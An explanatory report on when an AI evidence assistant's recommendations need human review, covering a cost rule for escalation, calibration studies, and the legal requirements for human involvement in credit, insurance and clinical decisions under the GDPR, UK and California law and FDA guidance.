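# When an AI Assistant's Evidence Needs Human Review: Regulated, Medical, Legal, High-Value and Destructive Decisions

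## What a human reviewer adds, and when review is worth its cost

An evidence assistant is an AI system that retrieves documents or records and presents them to someone who decides or acts, usually with an answer or a recommendation. A loan officer might use one to read an applicant's file, a doctor to search the medical literature, and a lawyer to find precedents. Some of these systems also carry out the decision by sending the refusal letter, paying the invoice or changing the database.

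An organisation that uses an AI assistant must decide which cases a person reviews, when they review them, and who is responsible for the result. Reviewing every case is expensive and protects less than it seems to if the reviewer mostly agrees with the assistant, but reviewing none lets every error take effect. The choice depends in large part on how often the assistant is wrong, how often the result is still wrong after review, how much harm an error does, and how much the review costs.

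### One request, from question to effect

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a hospital audit as its running example. An assistant must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record for a baseline level of creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), the time of the scan and the readings after it. It checks whether the patient was already on long-term dialysis, applies the published clinical criteria, and returns a verdict with citations and a stated confidence. Someone then accepts or rejects the verdict. It has no effect until the hospital acts on it, perhaps by changing how it prepares patients for scans.

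A person can step in at any of these steps. A clinician can clarify the question before the search starts, or supply a missing lab result halfway through. In prior review, a person checks the case before the decision or action takes effect, so the errors they catch never reach anyone. In retrospective review, they check the case, or a sample of cases, afterward. This is too late to prevent harm, so it suits effects that are easy to reverse. Reviewing a random sample also shows how often the assistant is wrong on cases that looked fine, which can't be learned by checking only the doubtful ones.

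Abstention and escalation are easy to confuse. Abstention means the system declines to answer because its evidence or confidence is insufficient, while escalation means passing the case to a person who has the authority to decide it. In the kidney audit, "indeterminate: lack of data" is a permitted verdict and sometimes the correct one. A hospital could accept that verdict and close the file without escalating the case, and it could also escalate a case in which the system answered with a confident "yes".

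Chatrath and colleagues tested a policy that sent every indeterminate verdict to review, whatever the stated confidence. They expected it to waste reviewers' time, but on average it sent 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% for a policy that used stated confidence alone. This was because indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time, while definite ones were right 75.7% of the time. An abstention can therefore be a sensible reason to escalate, at least where abstentions are often mistaken. This finding applies to these records and these 16 AI systems, and another hospital would have to check it for itself.

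### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger is a condition that sends a case to a human reviewer. Some triggers depend only on the decision's legal type, its value, or whether it can be reversed. For example, a refusal of credit is an adverse decision, meaning one that denies a person something or takes it away, and the law may treat it differently from an approval. A payment may exceed a set sum. Deleting the only copy of a record is irreversible, meaning nobody can undo its effects at an acceptable cost. An organisation can define these triggers before the assistant reads any documents, and they apply regardless of the assistant's confidence.

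Other triggers for review come from the evidence, such as a missing record, a disagreement between two sources, or low stated confidence. These appear only after the assistant has run, and they work only if the software detects the problem. If a search misses a document but returns others that look like a complete set, it won't trigger a review.

A human reviewer can also supply authority that the assistant lacks. Suppose a customer asks a bank to waive a late fee because the bank's own outage delayed the payment. The assistant may have complete evidence and read the fee schedule correctly, but waiving the fee would be a policy exception, a decision to depart from a written rule because of the facts of one case. Someone with the authority to grant exceptions has to make that decision, however confident the assistant is.

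### The cost rule

The idea of accepting a penalty to avoid an uncertain answer comes from work on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) treated character reading as a problem of statistical inference, with separate weights for errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. In 1970 he published a general result on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated his rule, which rejects a case whenever its probability of error exceeds a threshold set by the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of that for an error, so the machine should answer only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be correct.

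Let p be the chance of an error without review, L the money lost if an error occurs, and c the cost of handing the case to a human reviewer. Accepting the machine's answer costs p × L on average, so review is worth its cost when p × L is greater than c. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for agents built on language models, which should act alone only when their chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L.

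Chow's version puts a flat price on rejection and stops there. In an office or a hospital somebody then has to decide the rejected case, and that person can be wrong too. Let q be the chance of an error after review. A reviewed case now costs c for the review plus q × L for the errors that survive it. Review is the cheaper course when c + q × L is less than p × L, which rearranges to:

**(p − q) × L > c**

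*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves an equivalent condition for software that reads fields from financial documents. No single confidence threshold therefore suits every field, because a wrong digit in a payment amount does not cost the same as one in a fax number.

As an invented but plausible example, suppose the assistant is wrong in 2% of cases, a review costs $15, and 0.5% of cases are still wrong after review. Then p − q is 1.5%, and review is worth its cost when an error costs more than $15 / 0.015 = $1,000. Over 10,000 cases, the organisation spends $150,000 on review and cuts errors from 200 to 50, which is $1,000 per error avoided.

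If the reviewer catches only a quarter of the errors and everything else stays the same, errors fall from 200 to 150, review still costs $150,000, and each avoided error costs $3,000. Review is then no longer worth its cost for a decision with $2,000 at stake, though it was before.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Error rate after review (q) | Review pays when an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
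| All | 0% | $750 |
| Three quarters | 0.5% | $1,000 |
| Half | 1% | $1,500 |
| A quarter | 1.5% | $3,000 |
| None | 2% | Review never pays |

In the bottom row, p − q is zero, so no loss L is large enough to justify review. If a reviewer changes more right answers to wrong ones than wrong ones to right, p − q is negative, and a larger loss makes review even less worthwhile.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives another worked example, in minutes. A full check of a draft takes nine lookups of three minutes each, and an error that escapes wastes ten hours, so a full check saves time on average when the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer in the accompanying experiment was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose instructions included the error rate and the time figures. Across 540 sessions it nearly always checked everything or nothing, and it switched between the two close to the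 break-even error rate. The lookups caught every planted defect, so q was zero wherever the reviewer checked. Human reviewers seldom know the true error rate or catch every defect.

### Why p and q are hard to know

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. In the cost rule, it raises q towards p. Experiments with doctors, described under medical advice below, have measured the size of this effect.

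Carelessness only partly explains shallow review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a proposed code change as a decision that weighs effort against benefit, and a rational one when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for a reviewer who means to be careful. It reports that participants in a study of overreliance engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more salient. The chance that a reviewer catches an error therefore depends partly on design. For example, a wrong claim is easier to catch when its citation opens the exact passage rather than a 90-page PDF.

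If the reviewer sees only the documents that the assistant retrieved, review also won't recover a document that the search missed. For that kind of error, q equals p however diligent the reviewer is, unless the reviewer can search the record independently.

The other unknown is p. An average error rate is enough for a policy that reviews every case or none, but choosing which cases to review requires an estimate for each one. That estimate usually comes from the assistant's own stated confidence, so its reliability depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Act or Escalate?* shows that the expected cost of an agent's escalation policy rises as the agent's confidence diverges from its actual accuracy. Chow's rule, an older method, has the same weakness because it assumes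 the true probabilities are known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which the rule did poorly when the estimates contained significant errors.

In the kidney and other clinical audits, the 16 systems were much less accurate than their stated confidence implied. When they answered "no", their average stated confidence was 89%, but Chatrath and colleagues found them right 66% of the time. When they answered "medically ambiguous", their average confidence was 80% and they were right 34% of the time. A hospital that relied on the stated confidence for "no" answers would put p, the probability that an answer is wrong, at about 11% when it was 34%.

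Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still identify doubtful cases if likelier errors get lower scores. An organisation can then ignore the stated number and measure how often the assistant was wrong at each confidence level on past cases with known answers. The first cases it sends to review will usually yield the largest reduction in error per case. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes that, under Chow's optimal rule, rejecting cases removes the most error at the start and less as the target error rate falls.

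### Would the reviewer do any better?

A model's uncertainty is a poor reason to consult a person who is even less likely to be right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, built this point into model training and called the method learning to defer. In their example, a model that detects melanoma is unreliable on the non-pigmented form. Under Chow's rule, it should pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patient does better with the model's answer, and the model should defer more often on illnesses the doctor knows well. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions disadvantage some group of patients, a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases. Madras and colleagues show that the older approach is the special case in which the decision-maker's expected loss is the same on every example. Mozannar and Sontag (2020),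 in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the optimal policy as deferring when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also allow for a penalty each time the model consults the expert, which turns this condition into the cost rule applied case by case. Both methods need examples of how people decide, and Madras and colleagues had to simulate their decision-makers because real records were hard to get.

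Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, extend the idea to agents that can call on a person or a tool. They argue that the call should depend on the chance that help would materially improve the output, rather than on the agent's doubt. In their example, an agent confidently diagnoses an Alzheimer's patient as healthy. A trigger based on doubt would not call for help, although a clinician's further tests would have corrected the answer. No one can observe whether help would have mattered without giving it, so their algorithm also calls for help in a small random share of the cases that look safe.

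An organisation therefore has to test the reviewer too. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, propose a way to do this called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). They measure the reliability of the AI system and the reviewer together, as the share of cases accepted automatically times the accuracy on those cases, plus the share sent to a person times that person's success rate. They ran the 16 systems on 750 clinical audits, used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, and tested the threshold on the other half.

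GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, answering 72.8% and 72.5% of cases correctly. But meeting a reliability target of 76% required human review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence values, and the only setting that met the target sent every case to a person.

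For these results, the team assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time, rather than having clinicians review the escalated cases. Sonnet 5's estimated reliability is 85.6%, and 26.6 of those points come from assumed correct reviews (29.6% of cases, times 90%). The team states this openly and recomputes everything with less accurate reviewers. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, the average share of cases going to review rises from 53% to 76%, and in 311 of 496 combinations of system and target, the policy sends every case to a person. The team also reports that reviewers must be right at least 68% of the time for the arrangement with Sonnet 5 to pass, and at least 80% of the time for the one with GPT-5.4. A hospital could test its own staff against such a threshold, and it should do so on the escalated cases, which are likely to be harder than average.

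### What the rule has no term for

The $15 in the example covers the reviewer's time on one case but not the delay to other cases in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this delay as a congestion cost. Each extra minute on one draft lengthens the wait for the others, so the full cost of a review rises with the load. If the delay costs another $30, c becomes $45 and the break-even loss rises from $1,000 to $3,000. If a faster assistant doubles an organisation's output and the number of reviewers stays the same, the organisation has to review a smaller share of cases or give each one less time, and less time raises q.

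L is an average, so it does not distinguish many small losses from one severe loss. A hundred $1,000 errors and one $100,000 error cost the same in total, but the single large error may close a small firm. Chatrath and colleagues therefore allow for a separate limit on severe failures, though they do not test one in their clinical study. Irreversible actions are the clearest candidates for such a limit.

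The rule also doesn't specify whose losses to count. Suppose a wrong refusal costs an insurer $400 in complaints handling and costs the policyholder $5,000. With p − q at 1.5%, review saves the insurer $6 a case, so the insurer will not pay $15 for it. If both losses are counted, review saves $81 a case and is worth the $15. A deployer, the organisation that uses the assistant in its own work, has no financial reason to include the policyholder's $5,000 unless a court, a regulator or its own policy requires it to.

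The law can also require a human decision even when review would not be worth its cost. Where a statute gives someone the right to have a person decide, that right applies to a $300 credit limit as much as to a mortgage, and a deployer cannot answer a claim by showing that (p − q) × L was less than c.

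## Credit refusals and insurance denials: when the law says a person must decide

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Having an employee send the refusal letter may not be enough for a lender to comply. Article 22 may also apply to a company that only supplies lenders with information. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, told a woman who couldn't get a loan that it only sent information to lenders, who made the actual decisions. Her dispute with the agency reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in December 2023.

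### The SCHUFA score

SCHUFA scores how likely a person is to repay a loan. It places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group did. In this case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy.

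Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU answered yes in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), case C-634/21, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. This was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

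The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation. It then relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refuse consumer loan applications in almost all cases when the applicant's score is insufficient. A score with such a "determining role" itself significantly affects the applicant. The CJEU also considered a narrower reading, in which the score is only a preparatory act and the bank's refusal is the decision. Under that reading, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

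The ruling brought the score under Article 22, which prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, but it did not make credit scoring illegal. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on scoring provided an exception.

A loan officer's signature on the refusal therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22 if lenders nearly always follow the score. The same applies if a provider, the organisation that builds an AI system, sells lenders an evidence assistant that reads bank statements and returns a rating of "high risk" with the supporting pages. If the lenders refuse almost everyone with that rating, the CJEU's reasoning covers the rating too, even if the sales contract calls it decision support. The provider's legal position then depends on how lenders use the rating, which it may never see, so it has good reason to ask each lender how often staff depart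 from it.

How far the ruling extends beyond numerical scores is less certain. An assistant that fetches payslips and leaves the loan officer to assess them has not evaluated anybody. A written summary that recommends refusal is much closer to a score, though this case didn't involve one. The CJEU also didn't set a percentage for "strongly". A lender that follows the rating in 99% of cases is close to the facts of the Wiesbaden case, while one that departs from it in 20% of cases could plausibly argue that it makes its own decisions.

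### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 applies only when three conditions hold together:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or economic situation.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them "similarly significantly". The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

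When all three hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the person doesn't have to object first. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. To use health data or some other sensitive data in this way, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. This condition applies to an insurer that reads medical records, but usually not to a lender that reads only payment histories.

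An organisation has two lawful ways to use an assistant that recommends refusals. The first is prior review, where a person decides each case before the refusal takes effect. This takes the decision outside Article 22 if the person's involvement is genuine. The second is retrospective review, where the organisation relies on an exception to Article 22, lets the machine refuse, and has a person review the decision if the applicant asks. This puts much more of the work on the applicant, who has to suspect a mistake, request a review and wait without the loan.

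The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means, since a bank could usually have a person decide instead. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would let a contract justify an automated decision even where a person could have made it. The existing wording applies unless and until the European Parliament and the Council both approve the change.

### Why a signature is not enough

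The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has drafted a test for whether a person is meaningfully involved in a decision. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, it lists five criteria. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
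- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person before the organisation acts on it. Spot checks and random samples aren't sufficient because they leave some decisions without human review, though a random sample can help measure errors. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement in the decision. The ICO does accept the example of a manager who reviews an automated record of late arrivals and then decides to issue a warning.

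Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, looks more closely at reviewers' working conditions in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day has to read 21 pages a minute, so authority and training won't help. The AEPD would also examine whether the organisation limits how many decisions a reviewer can dispute or penalises reviewers for disputing them. It expects reviewers to have access to relevant facts the system did not consider. An evidence assistant that shows the reviewer only the documents it retrieved would not meet that expectation.

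The ICO found token approval when it examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers said the tools only supported their managers' decisions. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO describes a manager who receives each candidate's answers with a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Other candidates in the same round may have had a genuine human decision, so an employer can't establish compliance from the average time its managers spend per candidate.

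Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises an earlier ICO proposal to monitor how often reviewers agree with the system. Monitoring reports would flag reviewers who routinely agree and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The agreement rate alone is weak evidence. If an assistant is right in 98% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in about 196 of 200 cases, while one who approves everything agrees in all 200. A deployer learns more by placing known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewer catches.

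That count matters even when a reviewer passes the legal test. The ICO's criteria concern how a person takes part in the decision, but a reviewer with training, authority and enough time can still miss an error, as doctors did in the experiments described below.

### How other rules define the person's part

Other recent laws give the person different jobs, and they differ on whether the person must act in every case.

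| Rule | Decisions or systems covered | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decides before the effect or, under an exception, intervenes on request |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same effects, without meaningful human involvement | Usually intervenes on request |
| California's automated decision-making regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Interprets and analyses the output, with authority to change the decision |
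| California SB 947, from July 2027 | Discipline and firing | Corroborates the output when the employer relies primarily on it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | High-risk AI systems, including credit scoring | Oversees the system and can override or stop it |

The UK has moved furthest from prior review. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). A UK lender can now let software refuse a loan based on payment history without first showing that automation is necessary for a contract. The lender must still have a lawful basis for using the data, tell the applicant about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for health data and other special categories, so a health insurer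 has less freedom than a lender.

The act does not define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far a decision depends on profiling and lets a minister decide by regulation what counts as meaningful in particular cases. The ICO's criteria are also provisional. They will inform a statutory code, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expects the final guidance later in 2026.

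Whether California's regulations on automated decision-making technology cover a system depends on human involvement. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 and give consumers rights to find out about such technology and opt out of it, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Under the test quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, the technology falls outside the definition if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

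An earlier draft also covered technology that "facilitates" decisions. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, warns in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* that companies may now claim human monitoring that exists "in name only". The test partly answers this objection because it excludes a reviewer who merely clicks "approve". But the business is the first to judge whether its reviewers qualify, and a consumer who doesn't know about the system is unlikely to challenge that judgment.

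California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result, but the statute doesn't define "primarily". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* gives its start date as 1 July 2027. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reported that Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before as "overly broad". The version he signed doesn't cover hiring or promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

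Under SB 947, an employer cannot use an output unless the reviewer corroborates it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and identifies an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that the absences were protected leave, so the employer can't use the output. The reviewer found the problem by checking a different record. SB 947 also allows corroboration from the data that produced the output, and here the timecards would have confirmed the absences. A careful employer would therefore require reviewers to look beyond the system's inputs.

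Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness and those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027. They don't require a person to review every credit refusal. A lender's scoring system could have an override function that satisfies Article 14 and still make solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody uses that function.

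Colorado's 2024 AI act would require a deployer to offer an appeal after an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers later postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate a replacement, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to a Colorado lender's current duties.

### A doctor's name on an insurance denial

US health insurers can refuse to pay for care they judge not medically necessary. In March 2023, journalists at ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx for some of these refusals. The software compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged pairs that Cigna did not consider acceptable. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. According to the journalists, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims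 over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures and that the review denied no one care because it took place after treatment. A patient could still receive an unexpected bill. By the ICO's criteria, which do not bind a US insurer, these doctors had the authority to change the result and presumably the training, but no time to consider the individual case.

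PxDx also shows that the problem doesn't depend on advanced AI, because matching codes against a list is a simple rule. The ICO accepts that when software only applies a rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop takes, the person made the decision. That reasoning doesn't apply well to medical necessity, because whoever wrote the list never saw the patient.

The litigation over nH Predict concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people. The tool compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the estates of two policyholders sued UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth supplied the tool. They alleged that UnitedHealth used the tool's estimates to end coverage for care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies that the tool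 makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The insurer had told policyholders in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs could argue that using an algorithm instead broke that promise. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true, but the ruling shows that a company can create a duty of human review through its own contracts, without any statute on AI.

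The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of about 90%, because patients who appealed had their denials reversed about that often. It says only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 20 of 10,000 patients appeal and 18 win, we know that 18 denials were wrong and two were correct, but not how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be far below 90%. An insurer also can't cite its small number of appeals as proof that its denials are accurate. A sound estimate would require someone with access to the full medical records to review randomly chosen denials.

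Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An AI tool may assist, but it may not base its determination solely on data about a group of patients. California has since extended the idea from insurance decisions to treatment. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

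Medicare Advantage rules similarly require a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise to review a medical-necessity denial before the insurer issues it. February 2024 guidance from the federal agency that runs Medicare allows an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care. The insurer can't end coverage on that prediction alone and must look at the patient's condition.

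Neither SB 1120 nor the Medicare rules set a minimum time per case, and Cigna's denials already carried a doctor's signature. To show that a clinician actually decided, an insurer would need records of which files the clinician opened, for how long, and what reasons they gave for refusing. The mock-juror experiment below addresses whether signing also makes the clinician liable for the result.

### Automating approvals and reviewing refusals

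SB 1120 leaves insurers free to approve care automatically, and the Medicare requirement for expert review also applies only to denials. A lender could likewise let an assistant approve applications and send every proposed refusal to a person.

This asymmetry makes sense because the two kinds of error harm different people. A lender that approves a bad loan loses money and finds out when the borrower stops paying. If it refuses a good borrower, it loses only the profit on one loan and never learns that the person would have repaid. The applicant may lose a home or a car, or pay much more to borrow elsewhere. Lenders therefore have much stronger reasons of their own to check approvals than refusals. In health insurance, a denial, unlike an approval, also overrules a doctor who has usually examined the patient.

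But a wrong approval can also do harm. A borrower may take on a debt they can't afford, and a patient may have an operation they didn't need. A lender has less incentive to avoid unaffordable loans if it sells its loans or earns most of its money from fees.

Under the cost rule, with the figures from the earlier example, an approval is worth reviewing when a mistake would do more than $1,000 of harm. A $300 credit limit is well below that, so its approval can go unreviewed. For a $20,000 loan whose default would cost the lender and borrower $8,000 together, review saves an average of $120 (1.5% of $8,000) and costs $15. The lender should review that approval even if no law requires it.

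It can also be hard to say what counts as an approval. A bank may grant a loan at a punitive interest rate, and an insurer may approve 10 days of care when the doctor asked for 20. SB 1120 addresses the insurer's case by covering decisions that modify or delay care as well as denials. In recruitment, where places are limited, choosing one candidate means rejecting another. The managers the ICO described gave most of their attention to the candidates they were likely to accept, even though rejections need more human review.

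Article 22 and the UK's general rules cover any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, whether the outcome is good or bad for the person. The ICO's examples of decisions without meaningful human involvement include a bank automatically choosing which customers to offer a higher credit limit. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* limits its law enforcement provisions to "adverse" effects, but its general provisions have no such limit. A UK bank that automates only its approvals must therefore still offer the statutory safeguards when those approvals have a significant effect.

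A lender could reasonably have a person decide every proposed refusal, automate approvals below a set amount, and check a random sample of those approvals afterward. It still wouldn't know how many of its refusals were mistaken, because the reviewer can't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a small random share of the low-value applications it would otherwise refuse and record how many of those loans are repaid. The random checks in the algorithm from Kiyani and colleagues serve a similar purpose. The lender would have to accept some losses on these loans and keep the loans small enough for borrowers to manage.

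## Medical advice with sources: the FDA's test and what doctors catch

US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. The law doesn't require the doctor to review each recommendation. The exemption rests on the assumption that doctors who can check the advice will notice when it is wrong, and researchers have tested that assumption.

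### When software counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and some software counts as a device. Its developer may then need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some clinical decision support out of the definition. Clinical decision support is software that helps people make decisions about a patient's care, from drug-interaction alerts to evidence assistants. To fall outside the definition, software must meet all four of these criteria:

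| The software must | Can qualify | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | Software that reads a radiologist's written report | Software that reads the scan |
| 2. Display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies | Software that uses a single blood glucose result | Software that uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
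| 3. Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | A ranked list of treatments for a doctor | An insulin dose calculator for a patient |
| 4. Enable the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it | A ranking of cancer drugs with the full study reports | A ranking of depression treatments without them |

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The examples in the table come from the 29 January 2026 version, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

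The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. An AI system that reads mammograms is a device even if it explains its results well. An assistant that works from written records and journal articles can avoid being classified as a device if it also meets the other two criteria.

Under the fourth criterion, the developer must intend the software to let a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and must not intend the professional to rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating an individual patient. Both conditions concern the software's purpose and design. Neither requires the developer to show how many doctors open the sources or catch a mistake, though the FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests. The UK's ICO, by contrast, asks whether the reviewer actually considered the evidence in each case.

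### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), and it issued a corrected version on 29 January. Under criterion 3, software may give a professional options to consider, but not a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* calls this a relaxation of criterion 3. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

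Such software still fails criterion 3, so a developer depends on the FDA continuing not to enforce the rules. The developer also has to know when only one option is appropriate. If an assistant misses a suitable alternative, its output looks the same as if none existed.

The FDA also no longer treats time-critical use as a reason in itself to fail criterion 3. The 6 January text still contained a contrary statement, which a National Law Review commentary described as a possible oversight, and the 29 January version deleted it. This makes little practical difference, because the FDA says that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" still fails criterion 4. Its reason is that the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the recommendation.

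The FDA doesn't define "time-critical" in minutes or hours. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is a device that the FDA will regulate, while the same software predicting longer-term risk can qualify for the new enforcement policy. A sepsis alarm is time-critical, and so is software that uses daily heart rate and oxygen readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care. But software that suggests intravenous fluids for a hospital patient, based on daily blood tests, can be exempt. A hospital assistant that answers varied questions could move between these categories several times in an hour.

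The FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people have no time to consider other information. The only source it cites on automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. But the FDA's rule makes sense even if urgency doesn't affect bias, because a doctor with 30 seconds can't read a clinical study.

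Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers is a device, even if the same software for doctors would not be. The FDA refers developers to its older policies, under which it doesn't enforce the device rules for some software, and says it will add examples as appropriate. The developer of an assistant that recommends treatments directly to patients may therefore not know whether the FDA will enforce those rules.

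### An assistant that cites three studies and recommends a drug

Suppose a family doctor asks an evidence assistant how to treat a 70-year-old patient with depression. The assistant reads the patient's diagnosis, age and current medicines from the record, searches a database of clinical studies, cites three of them and recommends one drug.

The assistant meets the first two criteria because it uses written records and published studies. Criterion 3 is a problem because several antidepressants would often suit such a patient, and the FDA's policy on single recommendations applies only when one option is appropriate. The developer would be safer offering a ranked list.

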